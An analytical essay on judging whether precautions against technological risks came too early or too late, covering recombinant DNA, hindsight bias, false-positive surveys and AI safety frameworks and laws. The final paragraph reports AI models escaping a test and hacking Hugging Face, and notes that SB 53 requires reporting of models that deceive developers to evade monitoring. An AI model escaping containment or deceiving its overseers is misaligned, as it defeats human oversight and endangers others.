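Laboratory leaks of the period suggest that containment alone does not explain the absence of harm. In 1978 smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked in the building. Ordinary laboratories handling recombinant bacteria had weaker barriers than one licensed to hold smallpox. The bacteria were weakened to provide a biological barrier, but Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for a research institute concerned with risks from artificial intelligence, that they turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Some recombinant bacteria almost certainly got out, and no detectable outbreak followed.

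The years after the relaxation are better evidence. In 1983, Talbot wrote that over ten years of experiments, with millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, had demonstrated no hazard. Most of that work has since continued at the lowest levels of containment. If the precautions had been preventing a common danger, harm should have appeared once they were relaxed. If p is 10% and the relaxation lowered g, the chance that the remaining precautions would have hidden a real danger, to 5%, then the absence of harm leaves a probability of about half a percent that the danger was real.

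Comparing countries gives only limited help in judging the response to recombinant DNA, because their rules grew out of the same discussions. Britain set up its own advisory group and at first relied more on physical barriers than on weakened bacteria, while a European committee worked on guidelines from 1975 to 1980, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. But Walters says that industrial countries relaxed their rules roughly in parallel. No major research country left the field uncontrolled long enough to serve as a comparison.

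The verdict of "absent" applies to a class of experiments, not to every use of the technique. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox virus let it kill vaccinated mice, so a harmful combination was possible, although the virus was already a pathogen. When the advisory committee's members drafted simpler rules in 1981, they still wanted warnings about toxins and antibiotic resistance, both concerns from the 1974 letter. Unlike the rules for K-12, those for toxin genes were not a regulatory false positive.

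### Who defends it and who regrets it

Berg came to defend the episode mostly for the trust it earned. He told Grace that the public gave scientists credit for pointing out the danger themselves, which it would not have done if someone else had accused them. Walters agrees, and thinks the caution was prudent because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. He voted against the organisers' statement at Asilomar and for years afterwards called the whole affair a mistake.

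Grace separates questions that Berg and Watson tend to treat as one. The predicted dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, but scientists could reasonably urge caution even if they thought disaster was unlikely. She also asks what the precautions would have achieved if the danger had been real. If organisms escaped every month and the rules halved the rate, they would halve the harm from a stomach bug. If the organism could destroy civilisation, the same rules would delay the disaster by only about a month. So e, the share of harm prevented in the notation used for swine flu, depends on the kind of harm, and the Asilomar rules may have been too weak for the worst dangers.

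Historians object instead that the organisers decided which questions to consider. Sheldon Krimsky, quoted by Grace, says they concentrated on experiments that scientists wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and misuse. They deliberately excluded weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that Asilomar became a model in which scientists define the risks and leave the public to respond. Berg chose the guests himself, and the 16 journalists who attended had to hold their reports until the meeting ended.

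The complaint is fair, though it matters more for some topics than others. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting, and in 1982 the advisory committee relied on it when deciding not to add its own ban. But the Soviet Union, a party to the treaty, secretly used genetic engineering in its weapons programme. The question of laboratory safety also didn't cover risks to patients. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a young volunteer in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, died from the treatment. A meeting with more outsiders might have asked about weapons and medical uses sooner, and the Cambridge residents showed that people with no training could judge laboratory safety competently.

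Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) marked that anniversary together with the biological weapons treaty's. One of the five themes at the 2025 meeting was organisms intended for release, such as modified crops or microbes that clean up pollution. In *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an organiser of that theme says that the thinking of 1975 equated containment with safety, which is little help with organisms meant to leave the laboratory.

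### Does reversibility excuse an early response?

A response that people can undo costs less if the danger proves unreal. Suppose a measure has a fixed cost F that nobody can recover, such as new laboratories, and a yearly cost c until someone lifts it after T years. The bar for action becomes:

p > (F + cT) ÷ (e × L)

L is still the loss if the danger is real. The formula leaves out the cost of keeping the measure after the danger has proved real, because the government would then be paying to reduce a known danger. If F and c are each 1 and e × L is 100, the bar is 2% for a measure lifted after one year and 8% for one lifted after seven years, the time between the 1974 letter and the exemption for K-12.

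The feared harm was hard to reverse, because nobody can remove a bacterium that has spread through a population. Waiting for the first victims would have lost most of the benefit of acting. A small, temporary step against permanent harm can be justified even if that harm is very unlikely, and in 1974 nobody could have ruled it out. This is a good defence of the pause, and the later discovery that the risk was absent does not weaken it.

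However, a measure can be harder to reverse than it appears. Lifting a rule does not undo the delay to research or help the patients who needed a treatment sooner, which was Black's point in 1973. A measure may also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that would justify ending it, as Fredrickson says of the Asilomar rules. Officials can also grow attached to it. The 1976 rules had no clear procedure for revision, and Walters thinks this did more damage than their initial strictness, because proposals to change them looked like attempts to break them. By 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, was complaining that the rules were being relaxed too slowly.

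A grader should give credit for reversibility only if the response included the means to reverse it. Someone must be responsible for gathering the relevant evidence, there must be a date or procedure for reconsidering the measure, and the burden in the meantime must be small compared with the possible loss. The Asilomar statement met the last condition and, by calling for research and annual reassessment, most of the others. The 1976 rules, as first published, included no workable way to change them. Year 2000 repairs could not be undone at all, so they have to be defended on the grounds that the defect was known and the deadline was fixed.

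### Verdicts on recombinant DNA

By the outcome standard, the response was a modest overreaction. It delayed useful research by perhaps two or three years to guard against a danger that most of the experiments it covered did not pose. But Grace reports that Asilomar also forced better safety habits on biologists who had never learned to handle microbes, and these would have been worth having even without that danger.

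By the decision standard, the pause of July 1974 was timely. Experts disagreed about a harm that might have been irreversible, other laboratories were about to do the experiments, and the delay was short. A grader who requires demonstrated harm would never find the evidence sufficient to act, but under that rule no one could have acted until a dangerous organism had escaped and done harm. The strict rules of 1976 are harder to defend because the Asilomar plan already provided for graded containment, although NIH was under pressure from Congress and the public. Keeping the full rules for K-12 long after the Falmouth meeting was a mistake, and a grader should count those years as a late relaxation.

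By the process standard, the response began well and then faltered. Scientists warned of the risks before any accident, and NIH published its reasoning and paid for experiments that could have proved it wrong. But participants at Asilomar considered only laboratory safety, and the first rules had no procedure for changing them. NIH added one in December 1978, when it also brought more people from outside science onto the advisory committee, and then revised the rules about every three months.

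## Hindsight and the choice of cases

People who judge the responses to recombinant DNA and asbestos today know that the first caused no epidemic and how many people the second killed. This makes the biologists' letter of 1974 look overcautious and Lucy Deane's report of 1898 look prophetic, although both rested on suspicion at the time. Hindsight can mislead people in this way even if they have every date right. The choice of cases can also mislead them, because nearly every response will look late if the list contains only disasters.

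### Knowing how it ended

The founding experiments on hindsight bias appeared in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students at two Israeli universities a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group was not told the result. Four other groups were each told, in an extra sentence, that a different one of four possible results had occurred, so three of these groups got a false report. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the passage.

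In Fischhoff's study, students who were not told how a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21% to 38% among students told that it had. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, people gave a result a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The effect was strongest for results that had seemed unlikely, so a disaster nobody expected is the kind most likely to mislead someone judging the response afterward.

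The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who were not told an outcome rated it 4.3, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. In the same way, a grader who knows how a case ended will pick out the sentence in the old file that pointed to that ending and pass over the sentences that pointed elsewhere.

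Fischhoff then told 80 other students the result and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points. Another 94 students had to guess what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and their guesses rose by 8.7 points. This last task is very close to judging a past official's decision. The European Environment Agency relied on an ability these students lacked when it asked its chapter authors to judge in the spirit of the times.

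Knowing the outcome also changes how people remember their own predictions. Early in 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results of the trips were. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had occurred, and lower ones to events they thought had not. People who write histories of events they took part in may sincerely remember being surer than they were. The vaccine advisers who recalled their odds of a swine flu pandemic after none had come probably remembered them as lower than they were, so their 2% to 20% may be too low.

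Graders can use Fischhoff's figures to roughly check their own estimates. Suppose a grader who knows that the harm was real looks at the old evidence and puts the probability of harm at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Halving the odds to correct for hindsight gives 3 to 14, or about 18%. The factor varied from 1.2 to 3.5 across the 24 comparisons, so the corrected probability could be anywhere from 11% to 26%. A verdict of "late" is therefore unsafe if it rests on 30% exceeding a threshold of 20%, but an estimate of 90% would still exceed that threshold after correction.

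That check should stay rough, because attempts to repeat the 1975 study have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, failed with 431 people in Brazil, finding a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons. The third attempt also failed, but its summary matches the Brazilian one almost word for word, so the two may describe the same data. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias is probably real, since psychologists have also found it in medical diagnosis and labour disputes, but its size in any one setting is uncertain.

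Hindsight can have serious consequences in court. In October 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, suggest that the court, knowing about the earthquake, decided that the group should have known more than it did. The case wasn't purely about hindsight, because prosecutors also objected to the reassurance the group had given. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014.

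### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight bias distorts a grader's estimate of how likely an outcome was. Outcome bias can lead even a grader who has the probability right to mark a decision down because it ended badly. Baron and Hershey separated the two biases by telling people the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

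Across all the matched pairs, the students gave the successful version the higher rating 44% of the time and the failed version 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count, and the seven who said no were biased as well.

The bias extends to outcomes that never happened. In another experiment, a man chose $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if they read that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they read that it would have won. A counterfactual study can bias a grader in the same way. Once modellers have calculated how much ozone an earlier switch from CFCs would have saved, the ministers who waited look worse, although they could not have seen the calculation.

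Good luck can even lead people to overlook bad reasoning. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. The classmate could draw from a deck that was half red or from one whose make-up nobody knew. In two versions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards, but less sense after a red one. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let that person choose for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate switched for a good reason but lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

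Outcome bias has held up better than hindsight bias in replication. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). The effect of the outcome was 0.77 standard deviations or more, and 0.64 among people who said that the outcome should not count.

Baron and Hershey point out that if the grader doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a fair clue that something was wrong with the decision. It is therefore a reason to examine the records. Once the record is reasonably complete, the result adds nothing to the grade for the decision, though it still matters under the outcome standard.

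### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the result does very little to reduce hindsight bias, as Fischhoff's students showed. Asking them to argue for a different result does more. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, 194 neuropsychologists judged a patient's case, and fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they had to write down one reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct. One or two good reasons are enough, because people who have to produce a long list find it hard and may take the difficulty as a sign that the real result was inevitable.

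For a technology case, the grader would use only documents from the time to write the best short argument a competent official could have made for the opposite decision. Anyone grading the 1906 asbestos inquiry should be able to state why its members thought the disease was dying out.

Keeping graders blind to the result works better in principle, because they can't be swayed by an outcome they don't know. Fischhoff measured the bias against the answers of uninformed students, who were in effect blind graders. In practice, blinding is difficult because most adults know what asbestos did. A researcher can partly blind graders by replacing "asbestos" with "a mineral fibre" and the year with "year 1", and by mixing the file with similar ones on harmless substances. Expert graders will still recognise some of the files.

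Whoever assembles the file also knows the outcome, which may influence the choice of documents. A mechanical rule helps, such as including every item on the subject in three named journals and the inspectors' annual reports up to a cut-off date. Where hiding the outcome is impossible, researchers can at least measure how knowing it affects the grades, by giving half the graders the file with the outcome and half the same file without it, and publishing both sets of grades.

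### Who chose the cases

Baron and Hershey remark that people rarely set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. The same habit affects collections of case histories. The 14 cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* include no needless regulation. The collection can show how responses come to be late, but not how often, because it includes only late ones.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for the missing examples of over-regulation by searching the literature and interviewing experts, and found 88. Two of the three later worked on the agency's second volume. The study counted a case as a regulatory false positive if a regulator had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that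 the risk wasn't there. The phrase comes from the scale used by the UN's climate panel, where it means 67% to 95%. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as measures, but further study did not.

Only four of the 88 cases passed. The table gives the number in each category, counted from the full list in Hansen and Tickner (2013).

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
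| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm: nobody acted on it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk: critics dismissed one harm and overlooked another | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off: reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The false positives were the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of irradiated food in the United States, and a government decision in 1971 to plant extra maize against a blight that proved mild. Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

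The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his 2004 book in *Resources*. He took the cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, and chose old ones on purpose because scientists had since learned much more about many of them. He judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false.

Hansen and colleagues found 4 false alarms in 88 cases (4.5%), or 12.5% of the 32 cases classed as real or false. Mazur found 13 in 31 (42%). The samples are small, but chance explains little of the gap. If both were random samples, the 95% range would be about 5% to 28% for Hansen and colleagues' 32 cases and 26% to 59% for Mazur's 31.

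### Why the shares differ

Most of the gap comes from what each survey counts. Hansen and colleagues count government measures, so a baseless alarm can't be a false positive unless a regulator acted on it. Mazur counts warnings, so a baseless one is false whether or not anyone acted on it. The next table starts with Hansen and colleagues' categories and moves towards Mazur's way of counting.

| Which cases count, and how | False | Total | Share false |
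|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Only cases classed as real or false | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| The same, plus unregulated alarms counted as false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| The same, plus "too narrow" cases counted as false | 22 | 50 | 44% |
| Mazur's warnings | 13 | 31 | 42% |

The share rises almost tenfold from the top row to the fourth, although the facts of each case stay the same. The 35% and the 44% are upper limits, since some of the added cases involved real harm. The unregulated alarms, for example, include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

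The rule on narrow definitions is also hard to apply consistently. Hansen and Tickner reject nuclear power as a false positive because, even if the fear of accidents was overdone, the waste remains a danger. But they accept food irradiation as a false positive for consumers, though they say they can't rule out risks to workers or from terrorism. Treating the two cases alike would mean either removing irradiation from the four accepted false positives or adding some of the seven cases rejected as "too narrow".

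Unresolved cases matter as much. Mazur classified all 31 of his warnings as true or false, while Hansen and colleagues left 32 cases open, more than a third of their list. If regulators had acted in all 32 and every risk turned out to be real, the false share among settled cases would be 4 of 64, or 6%. If none did, it would be 36 of 64, or 56%. Reporting a single percentage hides this range. The two surveys also classify the same case differently. In 1959 Americans were alarmed by cranberries treated with a weedkiller that might cause cancer. Mazur calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and colleagues count it as unresolved.

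The 88 cases on the list are ones that critics called overreactions. Most came from a handful of books and articles, several of which set out to expose baseless health scares, and this makes the low number of confirmed false positives more striking. Some critics included the responses to ozone depletion and to asbestos in schools, and 11 of the 88 cases had involved no regulation at all. Writers who cite such lists as evidence of over-regulation should check each entry first.

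The same list can't show how rare false positives are among regulations in general, because it leaves out measures that nobody complained about and needless ones that critics missed. Recombinant DNA is absent from the 88, although the strict rules for work with the K-12 strain of *E. coli* fit both parts of the definition. Adding those rules gives 5 of 33, or 15%. Hansen and Tickner say that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but they are comparing lists compiled in opposite ways. Editors looking for late responses chose the 14 false negatives, while the four false positives are what remained after strict filtering.

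False positives may really be rarer than late responses. Hansen and Tickner note that American agencies have to get past judges and cost-benefit tests before they can act, and that officials who acknowledge a danger then have to do something about it. In 1991, for example, an appeals court struck down the American asbestos ban. Such pressures would produce many late responses and few needless ones, but this reasoning doesn't establish how rare false positives are.

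### Cox's criticism and the reply

Hansen and colleagues demanded high confidence before calling a risk unreal. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox complained that they demanded much less before calling one real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, says that they labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Among the reasons they accepted, he lists the following:

- a company had contaminated its own product;
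- scientists knew of no safe level of exposure;
- regulators had assumed the worst case, and the survey treated the assumption as a measurement;
- children might swallow contaminated soil, which counted as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real;
- a study had claimed a statistical association, sometimes an ambiguous one, and the survey treated it as a cause.

Under rules like these, a risk that doesn't exist can count as real. Cox offers this as another explanation for the shortage of false positives.

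Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal, and Hansen and Tickner took up the point again in 2013. They accept that sorting the cases is partly subjective and that other researchers might place some differently. They say they set out their categories openly so that others can repeat the work, and that the large number of cases makes them confident in the main finding.

Publishing the full list is a good answer because it makes recounts like the one above possible. The number of cases is a weaker answer. A large sample averages out random mistakes, but the mistakes Cox describes are all in the same direction and would remain with 880 cases. If nine of the 28 "real" risks were unreal, the false share would be 13 of 32, or 41%, about the same as Mazur's. Whether nine is plausible depends on the cases. Asbestos in schools, radon and second-hand smoke are likely to stay in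 the "real" column, but the column also includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, and the whole of "pesticides", a heading too broad for any single verdict.

### A false alarm can be a good decision

Hansen and Tickner defend all four of their false positives, at least in part, as reasonable when the government acted. They say it would be wrong to call the saccharin label unjustified, because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats and nobody could have known that the mechanism didn't apply to people. The agriculture department was right that the blight would return, and couldn't have foreseen the change in weather that probably made it mild. For irradiated food, they defend the government's 1968 decision to withdraw permission for canned bacon, which followed reports of harm in animals. They don't defend the later years of reluctance, when experts had largely agreed that the food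 was safe.

Their definition therefore uses the outcome standard. It covers measures against risks that turned out to be absent, whether or not the regulator had enough evidence to act. Under the decision standard, perhaps only the later delay over irradiation would count as a mistake. Like the rules for K-12, that delay was a failure to lift a restriction in time.

The same reasoning applies to the 28 real risks. A regulator can restrict a substance on a hunch and later prove to be right, and the survey counts that lucky decision among the sound ones. The percentages in the tables therefore measure how often alarms were false, not how often regulators acted too early. Calculating that rate, or the rate of acting too late, would require a sufficiency date for every case. No survey has worked out these dates, so a grader who claims that governments usually act too late, or usually overreact,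 has no base rate to support the claim.

### Early signs of a true warning

Mazur's book is also useful to a grader because it covers what people could see at the time. True warnings usually looked different from false ones from the start. More of them came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and fewer from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more likely to appear alone than among a run of other scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference, and warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were true about as often as the rest.

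The 1974 paper on CFCs fits this pattern. The 1973 letter on recombinant DNA partly fits, since its signatories were respected scientists but were reporting a worry rather than a finding. Deane's report does not fit, because she was a government inspector. Rachel Carson is another exception, according to the review of Mazur's book. She was a writer outside any research institution, and her warning about the pesticide DDT came at a time of other scares. Mazur also tested these signs on the same 31 cases in which he found them. The signs justify a modest adjustment to the estimated probability of harm, and a grader could check them against a new set of warnings.

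### Scoring people who acted early

Instead of looking for mistakes, AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had tackled a severe problem a decade or more ahead. The research group wanted precedents for present efforts to prepare for advanced AI. It collected 20 leads from the internet, from colleagues and by offering a bounty. One researcher spent about half an hour on each, scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, and combined the scores with these weights:

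| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 |
| Lack of feedback while working on a solution | 10 |
| Complexity of the prediction needed | 5 |
| Novelty of the threat or solution | 3 |
| Severity of the threat | 2 |
| Level of concern among scientists at large | 2 |
| How specific the solution was to the threat | 2 |

The physicist Leo Szilard's attempt in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret, included as a comparison case, scored highest at 7.24. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance scored 7.11, preparations for the year 2000 bug 5.76, and the Asilomar conference 5.70. Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol scored only 3.74 because he was fighting a problem that already existed. AI Impacts found no clear example as prescient as Szilard.

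These scores measure how early and how unaided people were, whether or not they were right. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that forecast mass famines that never came, scored 5.99, well above Patterson. The ranking is also sensitive to errors in dates, because years in advance carry 20 of the 44 points of weight. AI Impacts says that Fleming spoke more than 20 years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria, but hospital doctors were already reporting them in the 1940s. Its scoring curve gives 9.6 for 20 years' notice and 2.75 for none. Correcting this date would cut Fleming's total by about 3.1 points, moving him from second place to near the bottom.

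AI Impacts calls the ratings highly subjective and publishes a range for each. On average, the high estimate was 80% above the low one, and more than half of the cases could have scored above Szilard. The list is useful for finding cases to study more closely, but not for estimating how often early action succeeds.

### What a fair sample would need

A survey that could give base rates would start from warnings recorded before the outcome was known, such as every report of a possible hazard in certain journals between two dates. Each warning would fall into one of four groups, depending on whether the authorities acted and whether the risk was real. The European Environment Agency's cases all come from the group where the risk was real and nobody acted in time. Hansen and colleagues searched for the group where somebody acted and the risk was unreal. Calculating the share of unreal risks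 that authorities acted against, and the share of real ones that they neglected, requires all four groups.

Researchers would have to wait long enough for the harm to appear, which for a disease like mesothelioma means 40 years or more. Cases still open after that time should get their own column, with the totals worked out both ways, as above. Calling a risk real should take as much confidence as calling it unreal, which would meet Cox's objection. At least two people should sort the cases separately and publish how often they agreed. The decisions should be graded separately, by people who have seen only the evidence from before the decision.

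The sample would also need to be larger than any so far. If the true share of false alarms is about 12.5%, researchers need about 170 settled cases to estimate it to within five percentage points. If the share is closer to Mazur's 42%, they need about 375.

Mazur came closest to this design. He used a list that Lawless had compiled a generation earlier, so he could not pick cases to suit his conclusion. But Lawless had collected public controversies, so his list left out hazards that nobody argued about in public. British asbestos workers breathed dust for decades without any such controversy, and a survey of this kind would have missed that hazard.

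## Triggers and deadlines in AI governance so far

Unlike with asbestos or CFCs, nobody yet knows how artificial intelligence will turn out, so evaluators can still collect evidence before hindsight distorts it. Governments and AI companies have written down many triggers and deadlines in advance, mostly for "frontier" models, the most capable at any given time. Few of these commitments include a way to judge later whether they came in time.

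### The dispute over waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* is a summary of the science that governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. It calls the central difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), warns that governments which act early may lock in measures that don't work, while governments which wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Setting a bar for action means weighing these two errors against each other. The report leaves that to governments, so it implies no particular bar.

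Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, sided with waiting in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. He objected to rules "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and wrote that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case for waiting in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a technology changes society only as fast as organisations adopt it, which usually takes decades, so there is time to learn from harms as they appear. They favour gathering evidence and making institutions more resilient, and they think drastic restrictions on who may build AI could do harm by concentrating power.

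This position implies a low bar for research and a high bar, near the balance of evidence, for restrictions. It depends on waiting doing little harm. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that models that could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Adoption elsewhere may still take decades, but some of the most serious risks would arise at the companies that build AI.

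In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demands for evidence often serve to delay regulation. They point to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more research while holding damaging research of their own. They say AI companies also control much of the information, and some harms are easier to measure than others, so a high standard of proof will systematically neglect the harms that are harder to measure. They conclude that regulation should begin by producing evidence, and list 15 goals for such regulation, including registering models, reporting the computing power used and protecting whistleblowers.

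These measures impose little burden, so even a small probability of serious harm justifies them. They also make research more likely to find a real danger, and the leaded petrol case showed that waiting is defensible only when research is likely to find one. But the argument does not establish how probable serious harm must be to justify a ban or a forced pause, which would be far more burdensome. Demands for evidence are also not always a delaying tactic. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a study, and they delivered it within nine months.

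That study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), takes a position between the two. It counts modelling, simulations and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with harms that have already occurred. Its historical cases include the early internet, whose designers' choices proved hard to reverse, and the tobacco and energy industries, whose internal research reached the public too late. From these it argues for transparency and outside checks now. In the terms of the asbestos case, reasonable grounds for concern would be enough to require disclosure, but anything stricter would need stronger evidence. Like the European Environment Agency's collection, the report is weakened by using only cases where the danger was real. A history of recombinant DNA would have shown the drawbacks of early rules when the danger is absent.

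The two sides therefore disagree less about the probability of harm than about how much of the benefit of acting would be lost by waiting. With the example figures used for the value of waiting, the probability of harm needed to justify acting immediately is 17% if waiting loses a tenth of the benefit, and 4% if it loses half. Neither side has published an estimate of that loss, so anyone who judges the timing later will have to infer it.

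### Safety frameworks and "if-then" commitments

Since 2023 companies have tried to escape the dilemma by agreeing in advance what evidence will make them act. Under an if-then commitment, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing (the trigger), the company must have certain safeguards in place (the response) before it releases the model, or in some cases before it trains it further. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, notes that this approach suits people with very different beliefs about AI progress, because nobody has to act until a model has that capability. Companies that make these commitments answer the kind of question Russell Alexander put to the vaccine committee in 1976, when he asked what evidence would make the government change course.

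The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers write these thresholds. A typical one is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. A company might test for this by having two groups of novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps, one with the model's help and one without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including ten of the original sixteen. The other six faced no consequences for missing the deadline, because no one was responsible for enforcing it.

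The company that develops a model usually decides whether it has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the maker, much as Joseph Aub wanted for leaded petrol in 1925, and is stricter than the rules most governments have set. But Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. Companies can also change their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

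Open Philanthropy worries most that the tests are not on track for the role these commitments give them. If a test is too easy, models pass it long before they are dangerous, and the company must either act needlessly or rewrite the rule. If a test misses a real ability, the trigger never fires, and a grader who relies on the company's own threshold would find no sufficiency date and no fault. To avoid this, the grader has to ask when a competent outside tester would have found the ability, as with the research that nobody did on lead.

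### Dated duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, relies more on fixed dates. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for another group, mostly AI inside regulated products, a year later.

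A fixed date applies without anyone having to decide that a trigger has been met, but lawmakers can change it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have applied. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need for compliance were not ready. The European Commission had first proposed a countdown that would begin when it confirmed that the standards existed, with the two later dates as the latest the duties could start. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates because companies can plan around them and officials can't extend them.

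Whether the postponement makes Europe late depends on whether the original deadline was realistic. Lawmakers passed the Act in 2024 and allowed two years for the first group. If two years was a fair time to implement the rules, the new date makes them 16 months late. If standards on this scale need more than three years, the original date was a poor forecast and the rules are not late. Knowing how many people worked on the standards between 2024 and 2026, and when they began, would help settle this. The Act requires the Commission to evaluate it periodically, but does not require it to judge whether the dates were right.

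California enacted an AI safety law, SB 53, about a year after its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill. The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) list an order on AI in September 2023, an expert report in June 2025, and then SB 53, which Newsom signed later in 2025 and which took effect in 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but does not choose the thresholds in it. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with similar aims, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

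The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone is killed or injured. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. By August 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said that Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

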